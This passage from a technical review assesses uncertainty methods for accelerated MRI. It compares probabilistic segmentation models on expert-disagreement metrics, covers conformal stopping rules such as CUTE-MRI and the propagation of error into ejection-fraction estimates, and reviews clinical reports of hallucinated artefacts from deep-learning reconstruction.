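On lung CT with four annotators, its GED was 0.225, compared with 0.224 for PHiSeg, 0.252 for the Probabilistic U-Net and 0.607 for an ordinary U-Net. Its samples may have varied too much, though, because the average distance between them was 0.609, compared with 0.399 between the experts. If the experts' figure includes pairing each expert with themselves, which accounts for a quarter of all pairs, it would be 0.53 without those pairs, so the real gap may be smaller.

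The same paper tested the method on 285 brain tumour MRI scans. The main prediction was about as accurate as an ordinary network's. Whole parts of a tumour were present in some samples and absent from others. On average, 26% of the samples had a better Dice score than the main prediction, but this helps only if someone can identify them. Each scan had just one radiologist's outline, so the test could not establish whether the samples varied by the right amount.

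De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues argue that ten shared numbers are too few. In a test on artificial shapes, a model with two shared numbers produced shapes that were not in the data. On real scans, a model with many more collapsed to a single answer. Their replacement, Flow-SSN, passes a first random guess through a normalizing flow, which can represent more complicated links between pixels.

### Diffusion models and the 2026 methods

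A diffusion model for segmentation works like one for reconstruction, but it turns noise into a label map and receives the scan as an extra input at every step.

Rahman and colleagues introduced CIMD, one of the first diffusion models designed for ambiguous medical images. It takes 1,000 steps to produce each outline, and its training includes a term that compares the variation among its predictions with the variation among the experts. Its GED was slightly better than PHiSeg's on bone ultrasound with four annotators (0.295 compared with 0.312), but worse on lung CT (0.321 compared with 0.270) and on MRI of multiple sclerosis lesions with two annotators (0.733 compared with 0.681).

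CIMD did better on Dice for the best-matching sample (0.56 versus 0.51 on the MRI data) and on a new score that the team proposed as an alternative to the GED. One of that score's three components is the share of all expert-marked pixels that at least one sample includes. This component ignores false positives, so a single sample that marks the entire image would get a perfect result on it. The 1,411 image slices in the MRI test also all came from one patient.

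Wu, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *Volumetric Directional Diffusion*, start from the observation that experts often agree on roughly where a lesion is and disagree about its border. Their method, VDD, therefore generates only the disagreement:

1. An ordinary 3D network, trained on a consensus of the experts, draws a reference outline.
2. During training, the computer subtracts this reference from one expert's outline, adds noise to the difference, and teaches a second network to remove the noise.
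3. For a new scan, the second network turns random noise into a plausible difference in 50 steps, and the computer adds this to the reference.

With 16 samples on lung CT, VDD's GED was 0.208, compared with 0.581 without the reference outline, so most of the benefit comes from the first step. On kidney CT, VDD scored 0.196, compared with 0.651 for the best competing probabilistic method. VDD drew 16 outlines in 2.4 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, while two older diffusion models took 20 and 24 seconds.

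The MRI results were weaker. On multiple sclerosis lesions, VDD had the lowest GED, at 0.480, but the best of its 16 samples for each expert had an average Dice of only 0.63. A single outline from nnU-Net, a standard deterministic network, reached 0.69, and the Probabilistic U-Net's best samples reached 0.77. VDD depends on a good reference outline, and Wu and colleagues leave the effect of a bad one to future work. A reference is probably most likely to miss something when lesions are small and scattered.

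Ward and Imran (2026), in *SARFA*, adapted the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network that can propose several outlines for one image. For each outline, the computer calculates radiomic features, which are numbers describing the brightness, texture and shape of the enclosed region. It compares these with the features of the expert's region, and training adjusts the network to favor the outline whose features match best over the one whose features match worst.

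Ward and Imran report a GED of 0.206 on lung CT with four annotators and 16 outlines. Their MRI test treats three different parts of each brain tumour, such as swelling and dead tissue, as if they were three experts' outlines of the same region, so it does not measure disagreement between experts. The GED values in that test range from 2.6 to 8.4, and one setting in their tuning experiments gave 923, but the formula cannot exceed 2. The calculation probably contains an error, which also casts doubt on the lung result.

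### A fixed set of outlines in one pass

A network does not need randomness to produce several plausible outlines. In the example with two experts, a deterministic network that always returns both A's and B's outlines has a GED of 0. Gerard and Sullivan (2026) built a network of this kind in *Deterministic Mode Proposals*. Its several output layers return a fixed number of outlines, or proposals, in one pass.

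The training prevents all the proposals from becoming the same compromise. It pairs each expert's outline with a different proposal, maximising the total overlap within the pairs, and adjusts only the paired proposals. Each proposal can then specialise in one reading of the image. The method also works if each training step uses only one expert's outline and adjusts only the closest proposal, as long as other steps use the other experts' outlines.

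Gerard and Sullivan measured the average IoU between each distinct expert outline and the proposal paired with it. The table gives the results for lung CT with four annotators. The running times cover the whole test set and are approximate.

| Method | Outlines per image | Matched IoU | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode proposals | 8 | 0.82 | 5 minutes |
| Probabilistic U-Net | 8 | 0.72 | 7 minutes |
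| Probabilistic U-Net | 16 | 0.79 | 13 minutes |
| Diffusion model | 8 | 0.70 | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| Diffusion model | 16 | 0.75 | 3 hours 31 minutes |

The proposal network had an advantage because its training used the same kind of pairing as the test. Still, the result shows that standard segmentation networks are limited by returning only one answer, not by being deterministic.

The proposals do not come with reliable probabilities. A second output was supposed to identify superfluous proposals, but using it to cut the number from eight to about four lowered the matched IoU from 0.81 to 0.58. Gerard and Sullivan also tried to calculate how likely each outline was, but on lung CT their estimates were worse than assuming all were equally likely. Without probabilities, a doctor can see that a tumour might measure 3 or 5 ml but not how likely each is. The method assumes a small number of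 distinct possibilities, so it suits a lesion that may or may not be there better than a border that can shift by any amount. Gerard and Sullivan did not test it on MRI.

### How the results compare

The table gives the GED for each method that reported one.

| Method | Data | Annotators | Outlines drawn | GED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic U-Net | prostate MRI | 6 | 100 | 0.132 |
| PHiSeg | prostate MRI | 6 | 100 | 0.086 |
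| CIMD | multiple sclerosis MRI | 2 | 4 | 0.733 |
| VDD | multiple sclerosis MRI | 2 | 16 | 0.480 |
| Probabilistic U-Net | lung CT | 4 | 100 | 0.239 |
| PHiSeg | lung CT | 4 | 100 | 0.225 |
| Stochastic Segmentation Network | lung CT | 4 | 100 | 0.225 |
| Flow-SSN | lung CT | 4 | 16 | 0.207 |
| CIMD | lung CT | 4 | 4 | 0.321 |
| VDD | lung CT, in 3D | 4 | 16 | 0.208 |
| SARFA | lung CT | 4 | 16 | 0.206 (doubtful) |

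Comparisons between rows from different studies are unreliable. Different teams have reported lung CT scores for the Probabilistic U-Net of 0.239, 0.252, 0.324, 0.353 and 0.547. Wu and colleagues reported the highest score, evaluating whole 3D lesions instead of single slices. Rahman and colleagues reported 0.353, drawing only four outlines. The differences between these scores are larger than most improvements reported for new methods.

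### Few scans have several annotators

Having several experts outline the same scan is expensive, so few such collections exist. The QUBIQ challenge assembled some specifically to study disagreement, and *Annotator Consensus Prediction for Medical Image Segmentation with Diffusion Models* (2023) lists their sizes. Together with the collections above, they show how little MRI data there is:

| Data | Type | Annotators | Size |
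|---|---|---|---|
| LIDC-IDRI, lung lesions | CT | 4 | 1,018 scans |
| PHiSeg, prostate | MRI | 6 | 68 patients |
| QUBIQ, prostate | MRI | 6 | 48 cases |
| QUBIQ, brain growth | MRI | 7 | 39 cases |
| QUBIQ, brain tumour | MRI | 3 | 32 cases |
| QUBIQ, kidney | CT | 3 | 24 cases |
| Multiple sclerosis lesions | MRI | 2 | 5 patients |

The brain tumour set has only four test cases, and the number of annotators is also small for estimating a distribution. If one expert in ten would read a scan in a particular way, there is a 73% chance that none of three annotators does so, and a 48% chance that none of seven does. In those cases, a model that correctly proposes this reading would get a worse GED.

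### Impossible shapes

Some models produce outlines that no expert would draw. Many diffusion models segment each slice separately, so neighbouring slices can come from different random draws, and the stacked result is jagged or broken. Wu and colleagues measured this with an older model, CCDM, on lung CT. The best-matching samples had an average Dice of 0.75 when scored slice by slice, but 0.25 when scored as 3D shapes. This matters for volume measurements, which depend on all the slices.

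Some of these faults barely change the GED. If a model outlines a 100-pixel tumour perfectly but adds a separate speck of 3 pixels, the IoU is still 0.97, although a radiologist might take the speck for a second tumour. Anyone who relies on such samples therefore has to check the shapes directly, for example by counting the separate pieces.

### Expert disagreement and the true anatomy

A GED of 0 means that a model reproduces the experts' disagreement, which is not the same as uncertainty about the patient's anatomy. *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) attributes differing outlines both to the image, for example when its resolution is too low, and to the varied training and experience of the people who draw them.

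Some disagreement between annotators is only about conventions. *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation with Multi-decoder U-Net* (2021) reports relabelling the QUBIQ data because the annotators had followed inconsistent rules. If one expert includes the swelling around a tumour and another leaves it out, both may be certain where the swelling is. A model trained on their outlines would show a wide range of tumour sizes, which clearer instructions would remove but a better scan would not.

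*Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process* (2026) tries to separate the two sources. It models a reference distribution that depends only on the image, then adds a bias and a variability for each annotator. This can identify an annotator who habitually draws large outlines, but not a habit that all the annotators share, because nothing in their outlines distinguishes that habit from the anatomy.

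Experts can also agree on an outline that is wrong. *QU-BraTS* (2021), an analysis of a challenge on uncertainty in brain tumour segmentation, notes that the border between tumour and healthy tissue may be invisible on MRI and that only a biopsy could confirm it. If several radiologists follow the visible edge, their outlines will be nearly identical, and a model that matches them will show little uncertainty there, even though the true border may lie elsewhere.

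Accelerated scans add another version of this problem. If a reconstruction has lost a lesion, every expert will leave it out of their outline, and so will every sample from a model trained to imitate them. Recovering the lesion takes several reconstructions, each with its own outlines, because more outlines of the same image will still omit it.

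## Carrying reconstruction uncertainty into clinical measurements

A cardiologist who receives an ejection fraction of 37.5% needs to know how far off that number could be. An uncertainty map does not answer this, and a set of plausible images answers it only after further calculation. Monte Carlo propagation does that calculation by putting every plausible image through the same analysis:

1. A posterior sampler draws several reconstructions from one undersampled scan.
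2. A segmentation network outlines the organ on each reconstruction.
3. Software calculates the measurement from each outline.
4. The mean of these values is the estimate, and their standard deviation is its uncertainty.

Averaging has to come after segmentation and measurement. Suppose a segmentation network labels every pixel brighter than 6.5 as lesion. If 16 of 20 samples for the two-pixel scan show (5, 5) and four show (8, 2), the lesion size is 0 in 16 samples and 1 in four. The mean size is 0.2 pixels, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Averaging the images first gives (5.6, 4.4), in which the network finds no lesion, and the single result has no spread to indicate uncertainty.

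Complete samples can give the uncertainty of a volume, but pixel intervals and pixel probabilities cannot. This limitation applies to the pixel intervals that Giannakopoulos and colleagues present as a step towards automatically adjusting scan length.

*Uncertainty Estimation and Propagation in Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, the PHiRec paper, was the first to carry the uncertainty of a learned reconstruction into a segmentation, to the researchers' knowledge. They used one ordinary U-Net to segment all the reconstructions from the knee comparison described earlier, then mapped where the segmentations differed. The maps from PHiRec's samples correlated best with the segmentation errors, but the researchers did not test coverage or calculate volumes.

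Some measurements, such as T2*, come from a fit instead of an outline. T2* is a time constant that describes how quickly the signal in a voxel fades, and software estimates it from images taken at successive moments. The reconstruction errors in these images are related, so *CUPA-T2* (2026) samples them together. Its training also encourages the fitting network to output a high variance where the reconstruction is uncertain. This made the two uncertainties match more closely but worsened calibration somewhat, possibly because the fit also has errors unrelated to the reconstruction.

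### An ejection fraction near a treatment threshold

A left ventricle that holds 120 ml when full and 75 ml after contracting has pumped out 45 of the 120 ml, an ejection fraction of 37.5%.

Suppose the emptied volume has a standard deviation of 6 ml across the plausible reconstructions, and the filled volume is exact. The ejection fraction then has a standard deviation of 6/120, or 5 percentage points, so one standard deviation either side of the reported 37.5% gives a range of 32.5% to 42.5%. That range includes 35%, a threshold cardiologists use when deciding whether to implant a defibrillator. If the errors are normally distributed, there is a 31% chance that the true value is below the threshold.

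The filled volume is uncertain too, and the result depends on how the two errors are related. The table assumes a standard deviation of 6 ml for both volumes, except in the first row.

| Errors in the two volumes | Standard deviation of the ejection fraction |
|---|---|
| Only the emptied volume is uncertain | 5.0 points |
| Independent | 5.9 points |
| Always equal and in the same direction | 1.9 points |
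| Always equal and in opposite directions | 8.1 points |

Fischer and colleagues draw 20 reconstructions of the full ventricle and 20 of the emptied one, then combine every member of the first group with every member of the second to get 400 ejection fractions. This treats the errors in the two volumes as independent. If the errors usually go in the same direction, as when blur makes the ventricle look too large both before and after it contracts, much of the error cancels in the ejection fraction, and this method would overstate the spread. The 400 values also contain no more information than the 40 reconstructions used to calculate them.

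### Stopping the scan when the measurement is precise enough

CUTE-MRI, which Fischer and colleagues introduced in August 2025, uses this calculation to decide how long a scan should last. The scanner first records enough data for 32× acceleration. The computer draws 20 reconstructions with PHiRec, the conditional VAE described earlier, segments each one, and calculates the mean and standard deviation of the resulting measurements. It multiplies the standard deviation by a conformal correction factor to get an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time. If the interval is narrower than a preset limit, the scan stops. Otherwise the scanner adds data to reach 28×, then 24×, and so on down to 4×.

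The team tested this on the volume of the cartilage behind the kneecap, a marker for osteoarthritis, and on the ejection fraction. They limited the width of the interval to 0.5 cm³ for the volume and 15% for the ejection fraction. They simulated the gradual recording by hiding parts of existing scans.

| | Knee | Heart |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects for training the segmentation network | 81 | 20 |
| Subjects for validating it | 28 | 5 |
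| Subjects for calibration | 10 | 5 |
| Subjects for testing | 36 | 10 |

For the heart, another 94 subjects without manual outlines could still help to train and validate the reconstruction model. Each body part needed a separate PHiRec model for each of the eight acceleration factors, and each model trained for ten days on a data-centre graphics card. Once trained, the system took about 28 milliseconds per slice for the whole calculation, or less than 0.4 seconds for a heart scan and less than 4.5 seconds for a knee scan.

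The table compares stopping with and without the conformal correction.

| | Knee, uncorrected | Knee, corrected | Heart, uncorrected | Heart, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average acceleration at the stop | 32× | 4.35× | 13.2× | 8.3× |
| Average measurement error | 0.91 cm³ | 0.42 cm³ | 16.5% | 5.9% |
| Coverage (target 90%) | 17.6% | 61.1% | 20.0% | 85.7% |

Without correction, every knee scan stopped at the first opportunity, when the volume was still off by 0.91 cm³ on average. The uncorrected intervals seem to extend only one standard deviation either side, which would give 68% coverage even if the model were perfect and the errors normally distributed. The actual coverage of 17.6% implies that the stated standard deviations were about four and a half times too small. For the heart, they were about four times too small.

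The correction changes only the width of the interval, so it did not make any individual estimate more accurate. The errors fell because wider intervals kept the scanner running for longer. The knee scans nearly always ran to the end. The simulation could not go below 4×, so an average of 4.35× means only a few of the 36 scans can have stopped earlier. A fixed 4× protocol would have taken about as long. The heart scans did save time, since they stopped at about 8× on average.

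The heart measurements may not have been precise enough, because an interval from 31% to 45% would end the scan even though it includes the 35% threshold.

*Multiparameter Uncertainty Mapping in Quantitative Molecular MRI using a Physics-Structured Variational Autoencoder* (2026) also tracked how intervals narrow as data arrive, using a series of images of a mouse with a tumour. Together, the images reveal tissue properties such as the rate at which protons move between large molecules and water. In 96.5% of the comparisons, the error from stopping early was smaller than the bound the interval gave. This error is the difference from the model's own estimate after the full series, so it does not include mistakes that persist to the end.

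### Why the intervals missed their target

Both corrected coverages are below 90%. Fischer and colleagues think the likely cause is a distribution shift, meaning the test subjects differed from the calibration subjects. The experiment's design has two other weaknesses that they do not discuss.

The heart data had only five calibration subjects, but a finite interval with guaranteed 90% coverage needs at least nine, as explained earlier. The heart intervals were finite, so the team must have used a different threshold, presumably the largest of the five scores. That guarantees 83% coverage (5/6), and only on average over possible calibration sets. With five subjects, there is a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that the actual coverage is below 70%.

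The other problem comes from the stopping rule, because a scan is more likely to stop when its interval is too narrow, as with the image-quality bounds described earlier. Suppose the intervals at 8× contain the true value for 90% of patients overall, but for 84% of the half with narrow intervals and 96% of the half with wide ones. The patients with narrow intervals stop at 8×, with 84% coverage. If the others continue to 4× and have 90% coverage there, overall coverage is 87%.

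Chance variation in the samples makes this worse. A standard deviation calculated from 20 normally distributed values is typically off by about 16%. Some scans will therefore stop because the 20 samples happened to be similar, and this can happen at up to eight points in each CUTE-MRI scan.

The contribution of each cause differs between the two body parts. The knee data had ten calibration subjects, just enough for a finite interval. The intervals covered 22 of 36 test knees (61.1%). If the calibration and test knees had been exchangeable and all scans had run to 4×, the chance of covering 22 or fewer would have been 1.6%. Selection by the stopping rule cannot explain much of the shortfall, because few knees stopped early. The best explanation for the knee result is therefore the distribution shift that the team suspects. The calibration knees came from the training and validation parts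 of a public collection and the test knees from its separate test part, so the split between them was not random.

The heart result comes from too few test subjects to confirm or refute the coverage guarantee. A coverage of 85.7% is impossible with ten test subjects but fits six out of seven, and Fischer and colleagues do not say why three might be missing. Six out of seven is compatible with a true coverage anywhere from about 42% to 99.6%.

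The team also points out that intervals wide enough to reach 90% coverage might rarely meet the limit, in which case most scans would run to the end and the adaptive method would save nothing. They conclude that the underlying measurements have to become more accurate.

### Calibrating all the steps together

The selection problem has a solution. In *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems*, the researchers replace the separate guarantee for each step with a joint one:

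P(the true value is in the intervals at all steps) ≥ 90%

If every interval contains the true value, the last one does too, no matter when the scan stops. The stopping rule can then depend on the intervals in any way without breaking the guarantee.

A simple way to limit the combined error rate is to raise the coverage of each interval. With eight steps, as in CUTE-MRI, intervals with 98.75% coverage would have a combined error rate of at most 8 × 1.25%, or 10%. But a finite interval at that level needs at least 79 calibration subjects. The intervals are also wider than necessary, because a patient whose interval is wrong at 8× is likely to have a wrong interval at 12× too, and adding the error rates counts that patient twice.

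The minimax method accounts for this overlap. For each held-out scan, it calculates the error score at every step and uses another set of scans to convert each score into a rank between 0 and 1. It keeps only the worst rank for each scan and calibrates that rank in the usual way. Because the ranks put all the steps on the same scale, a step with large scores does not make the intervals for the others needlessly wide.

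The researchers tested this on the simulated knee scan described earlier, which stops once a bound on image quality is good enough. Joint calibration reached the target coverage, which separate calibration missed, but with a lower average acceleration. In a second test, the scan continued until the intervals for up to five diagnoses were all narrow enough. Joint calibration again reached 90% coverage, and the average acceleration fell as the number of diagnoses grew. These tests used 656 image slices for the ranks and 1,073 for calibration, far more data than the five heart subjects in CUTE-MRI. Joint calibration still requires exchangeable cases, so it would not have repaired a distribution shift in the knee data.

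### Intervals for a diagnosis

Before CUTE-MRI, Wen, Ahmad and Schniter's *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* (2024) had applied to the detection of meniscus tears the idea of scanning until a result is certain enough. Their measurement is the output of a classifier, a network that estimates the probability that a knee image shows a tear. They aim to compute an interval that contains the output the classifier would give for the fully sampled image.

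They compared three ways to build the interval:

- **Absolute residuals** use a single reconstruction from VarNet and add the same margin to the classifier's output for every image.
- **Locally weighted residuals** use 32 posterior samples and scale the standard deviation of the classifier's outputs, as CUTE-MRI does with volumes.
- **Conformalized quantile regression** takes a low and a high quantile of the 32 outputs and moves both limits by a fixed amount.

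For example, if the low and high quantiles are 0.20 and 0.60 and calibration gives a margin of 0.05, the third method's interval runs from 0.15 to 0.65. The margin can also be negative, which narrows the interval.

In the scanning experiment, data collection started at 16× acceleration and moved through 8×, 4× and 2× towards a full scan, stopping once the 99% interval was narrower than 0.1. Wen and colleagues calibrated on 92 knees and tested on eight, half of which had a tear. The last column shows the distance between the middle of the interval and the full-scan output in each knee's worst slice, averaged over the knees.

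| Method | Average acceleration | Coverage | Average worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute residuals | 2.0× | 99.1% | 0.032 |
| Locally weighted residuals | 5.2× | 99.2% | 0.020 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 6.8× | 98.7% | 0.044 |

Absolute residuals give every image the same interval width, so every scan had to continue to 2×. The other two methods could stop early on easy images. The fastest method also had the largest errors, although eight knees are too few to rank the methods with confidence. Coverage was close to 99% despite separate calibration at each step, but a small loss would be hard to detect in so few cases.

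These intervals describe only the uncertainty that the accelerated scan adds. If the classifier misses a tear on the full scan and gives it a probability of 0.05, an interval from 0.03 to 0.07 is correct by this definition but useless to the patient. The interval can also be very narrow when the classifier's output on the full scan is uncertain, such as 0.5.

Puglisi, Jaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Policy Design in Task-Driven MRI Acquisition*, used the classifier's confidence as the stopping signal. At every step, they adjusted its probabilities to match how often held-out slices had the abnormality, and they stopped acquiring data once the probability of either answer reached a threshold. Unlike the interval of Wen and colleagues, this signal includes the classifier's uncertainty. Each slice could receive up to 32 readouts (single lines through k-space), the number that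 corresponds to 4× acceleration.

With a threshold of 95%, slices with a meniscus tear received 30.2 readouts on average and slices without one received 9.9. Most of this difference was due to the position of the slice rather than the presence of a tear, because slices without a tear received 26.4 when they came from the part of the knee where tears usually occur. Slices near the edge of the knee are easy to rule out whether or not the patient has a tear elsewhere.

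Puglisi and colleagues also tested choosing each scan line based on the data already collected from the patient. This gave no consistent advantage over a learned order that was the same for everyone. In a repeat of an earlier method for which such an advantage had been reported, a version that ignored the patient's data did as well or better. Adapting the length of the scan, however, was useful in these tests. The scans were simulated with a single coil and images of 128 × 128 pixels, so results on a real scanner could differ.

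### What a single outline per image leaves out

CUTE-MRI segments each reconstruction with a deterministic network, so the 20 volumes differ only because the images do. If the network always overestimates cartilage volume by 10%, the spread does not reveal that error. On a full scan with no noise, the spread would be zero, although experts might still disagree about the cartilage border.

The conformal correction partly compensates for this. In CUTE-MRI, the true values come from manual outlines, so segmentation errors increase the correction factor. But the same factor applies to all patients. Suppose the segmentation error has a standard deviation of 5 ml for everyone, and reconstruction adds an independent error of 1 ml for patient A and 4 ml for patient B. The total standard deviations are then √(1² + 5²) = 5.1 ml for A and √(4² + 5²) = 6.4 ml for B, but the stated ones are 1 ml and 4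 ml. A correction factor large enough for A would give B a standard deviation of about 20 ml, and one that suits B would give A only 1.6 ml. Any factor in between would make the scanner stop too early for A and too late for B.

A segmentation model that produces several plausible outlines, such as PHiSeg or a Stochastic Segmentation Network, would supply the missing part. The variance of a measurement w then splits into two terms:

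Var(w | y) = Var[E(w | x)] + E[Var(w | x)]

The first term is the variation between reconstructions, after averaging over the outlines of each one. The second is the variation between outlines of the same reconstruction, averaged over reconstructions. To estimate both, one could sample 20 reconstructions and five outlines of each, which gives 100 volumes. If only the total matters, one random outline per reconstruction is enough.

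In the ejection-fraction example, the emptied volume varied by 6 ml because of the reconstruction. If the outline adds an independent 4 ml, the total is √(6² + 4²), or 7.2 ml, and the standard deviation of the ejection fraction rises from 5 to 6 points. The outlines of the full and the emptied ventricle should also be drawn in the same style, because an expert who draws large outlines will usually do so in both images, and much of the error then cancels.

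Separating the terms would also allow a better stopping rule, which would end the scan once the reconstruction term is small compared with the outline term. More k-space data can reduce the 6 ml from reconstruction, but even a full scan leaves the 4 ml from the outline, so scanning longer cannot meet a 3 ml target.

Neither term includes uncertainty about the networks. Wen and colleagues suggest adding it by also sampling the reconstruction model's weights, and the same would work for the segmentation model. The combined spread would still need calibration against data from held-out patients, because both models can be overconfident.

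### Training the scan and the outline together

InfoMRI, from *Information-Theoretic Optimization for Task-Adapted Compressed Sensing Magnetic Resonance Imaging* in April 2026, combines the two sources in another way. One system learns which k-space samples to record, how to reconstruct the image and how to outline the organ. Its training aims to maximise

I(Y; T) − βI(Y; X)

where Y stands for the recorded data, T for the outline and X for the image. The mutual information I(Y; T) measures how much the data reduce the uncertainty about the outline. For segmentation β is negative, so the system also earns credit for data that determine the image.

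Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for real scans, so the researchers use a lower bound:

I(Y; T) ≥ H(T) + E[log q(t | y)]

Training cannot change H(T), the uncertainty about the outline before the scan. The second term is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the expert's outline. Training raises it by improving the model and by choosing k-space samples that make the outline easier to predict.

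Each outline comes from a random latent code, as in the Probabilistic U-Net, but here the code depends on the undersampled data instead of a finished image. The outlines can therefore differ because data are missing or because experts disagree. A single trained model handles a range of acceleration factors, but it does not adapt the sampling pattern to the patient.

The main test used prostate MRI with outlines from six experts. The table compares InfoMRI with Tackle, a deterministic system that also learns its sampling pattern. A low GED means the model's outlines are distributed like the experts'.

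| Acceleration factor | GED, InfoMRI | GED, Tackle | Dice, InfoMRI | Dice, Tackle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 0.094 | 0.107 | 0.955 | 0.962 |
| 16× | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.947 | 0.957 |
| 32× | 0.114 | 0.222 | 0.943 | 0.924 |

At the modest acceleration of current clinical scans, InfoMRI's outlines overlapped slightly less with the experts' than Tackle's did, and its Dice score was higher only at very high acceleration. InfoMRI had a better GED throughout, but Tackle returns only one outline, which cannot match six differing experts, and the comparison did not include another probabilistic method. The expected calibration error was similar at 8× (1.0% for InfoMRI and 0.8% for Tackle) and clearly lower for InfoMRI at 32× (1.4% compared with 3.3%).

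The pattern was similar for brain tumours. InfoMRI had a lower Dice score than SemuNet, another deterministic system, at 8× (0.787 against 0.814) but a higher one at 32× (0.728 against 0.707). All of these scans were simulated with a single coil.

Joint training makes a measurement harder to check. In CUTE-MRI, someone who doubts a volume can check whether the outline follows the visible border in the reconstruction used to measure it. InfoMRI produces its image and its outlines through separate decoders, so an outline can include tissue that the displayed image does not show. InfoMRI's samples could provide a range of prostate volumes within a fraction of a second, but the researchers evaluated outlines, not measurements, so it is unknown how often that range would contain the true volume.

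## Errors found in accelerated clinical scans

Most of the errors described so far were found in simulated accelerated scans. Since hospitals began using commercial reconstruction networks, radiologists have also compared real accelerated scans with standard ones. These comparisons mostly favour the networks, but they have revealed false details and missed lesions.

### Good images with new artefacts

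In *Deep resolve boost in 2d MRI for neuroradiology*, Hakim, Rohner and colleagues compared brain scans made with Siemens's Deep Resolve Boost with standard scans. Iagaru and colleagues quote the results, in which image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases. An MRI examination consists of several sequences, each producing one type of image, and the quoted results also show that quality was at least as good as on the standard scan in 95.7% of the accelerated sequences.

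84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, and artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. The artefacts commonly affected the brainstem and the deep grey matter. The accelerated scans also showed the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum less clearly.

If the percentages refer to the same sequences, at least 79% (84.8 − 5.5) had a new artefact despite acceptable quality, since only 5.5% had worse than fair quality.

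A commercial product introduced hallucinations into the accelerated images of two patients. These new artefacts, in the temporal lobes, could have been mistaken for disease, although the accelerated images had less noise and looked slightly better overall. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, confirmed that there were no lesions.

Iagaru and colleagues cite this study as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare, but its percentages are for artefacts, which Haller and colleagues define as any feature that the imaging technique has invented. That definition covers much more than hallucinations, so the percentages don't establish the claim. Radiologists recognise many artefacts immediately, so the share of sequences with a convincing false lesion could be far below 84.8%. Lesions that the network removed would not count as new artefacts.

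*Deep Learning-Enhanced T1-Weighted Imaging for Breast MRI at 1.5T* (2025) reported a similar result for breast scans. Both radiologists who assessed the images gave the deep-learning images higher scores for overall quality and sharpness, but also found significantly more artefacts in them. On one set of images, the extra artefacts were in the middle of the chest, away from the tissue that matters for the diagnosis, which makes them easier to dismiss than an artefact in the brainstem.

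Siemens warns that radiologists who learned on conventional images can misread smooth regions in images from its Deep Resolve Boost software. Zeller explains in *Helpful Hints for Using Deep Learning Image Reconstruction* that the company trained the software to remove noise while staying consistent with the raw data, so it tends to smooth regions that would look very noisy in a conventional image.

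In a conventional image, readers can recognise a poorly measured region by its visible grain, but the network removes that grain. This may partly explain why the artefacts in the brain study were common in deep structures, which an accelerated scan measures least well because they lie furthest from the receiver coils around the head.

### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

Research networks produced hallucinations before these products were widespread. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, teams reconstructed images from undersampled data from clinical scanners. Iagaru and colleagues report that hallucinations appeared even among the highest-ranked entries. According to Heckel and colleagues, the top entries were all networks trained directly on pairs of undersampled data and reference images.

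An image with a high SSIM can still contain such errors. The challenge is six years old and its entries were not products, so its results can't be used to estimate how often these errors occur on current scanners.

### Image quality and cancer detection

In *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues (2024) used a second network as the reader to measure the effect on diagnosis directly. They argue that hallucinations are so uncommon that studying them with radiologists would take an impractical number of readings.

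They collected T2-weighted prostate scans of 1,535 men from three Dutch hospitals. Radiologists had outlined every lesion that was likely to be a significant cancer, and 48% of the men had at least one. The experiment had four steps:

1. The computer converted each finished image back into simulated k-space and kept a quarter or an eighth of the lines.
2. A U-Net, trained to maximise SSIM, reconstructed the image.
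3. A detection network, trained only on the full scans, marked likely cancers on the result.
4. The team compared the marks with the radiologists' outlines in 306 men whose scans neither network had trained on.

The detection score is the area under a curve that plots the share of lesions found against the number of false alarms per patient, from 0.1 to 2.5. The last column of the table shows the average share of lesions found, which is this area divided by the width of the range, 2.4. "No network" means a plain inverse Fourier transform of the undersampled data.

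| Images | SSIM | Detection score | Average share of lesions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 1 | 1.58 | 66% |
| 4×, U-Net | 0.78 | 1.33 | 55% |
| 4×, no network | 0.68 | 1.29 | 54% |
| 8×, U-Net | 0.67 | 1.12 | 47% |
| 8×, no network | 0.51 | 0.95 | 40% |

Detection was significantly worse at 4× acceleration than on the full scans, with or without the U-Net. The U-Net raised SSIM at both acceleration factors, but its effect on detection was too small to distinguish from chance.

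In the study by Van Lohuizen and colleagues, at 4× the U-Net recovered 31% of the SSIM lost to undersampling and 14% of the lost detection score. At 8×, it recovered 33% and 27%. Most of the loss remained by either measure. They conclude that the network recovered visual quality but not the detection rate, which overstates the contrast.

When patients are counted instead of lesions, the additional errors on the 4× scans are false alarms. At the threshold the team chose, the detector identified 84% of the men with a likely cancer on both the full and the 4× scans. But the share of men without one whom it wrongly flagged rose from 25% on the full scans to 46% on the 4× scans.

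In one example, the reconstruction contained a slight break in brightness at the edge of the prostate, and the detector marked a lesion that did not appear on the full scan. In another, the detector missed a lesion that it had found on the full scan.

It is uncertain how much of this would occur when a radiologist uses a commercial product. The U-Net had no data-consistency step and used simulated data. Its SSIM of 0.78 at 4× acceleration is far below the 0.959 that Giannakopoulos and colleagues reported for brain scans. The detector was given only T2-weighted images, whereas a radiologist would also have diffusion-weighted images, which show how freely water moves in the tissue.

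The team chose not to retrain the detector on reconstructed images because radiologists aren't retrained on them either, and a retrained detector might learn to treat hallucinations as normal. But a network trained only on clean images can also fail when the texture changes in harmless ways, as the segmentation networks described earlier did.

One experienced radiologist compared full and accelerated images of 30 men, half of whom had the largest changes in the detector's results. Agreement between the radiologist and the detector, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.4 at 8× but only 0.2 at 4× (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.50). At 4×, which is closer to clinical practice, the detector may therefore have been reacting to differences that a radiologist would not consider important.

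### What readers accept

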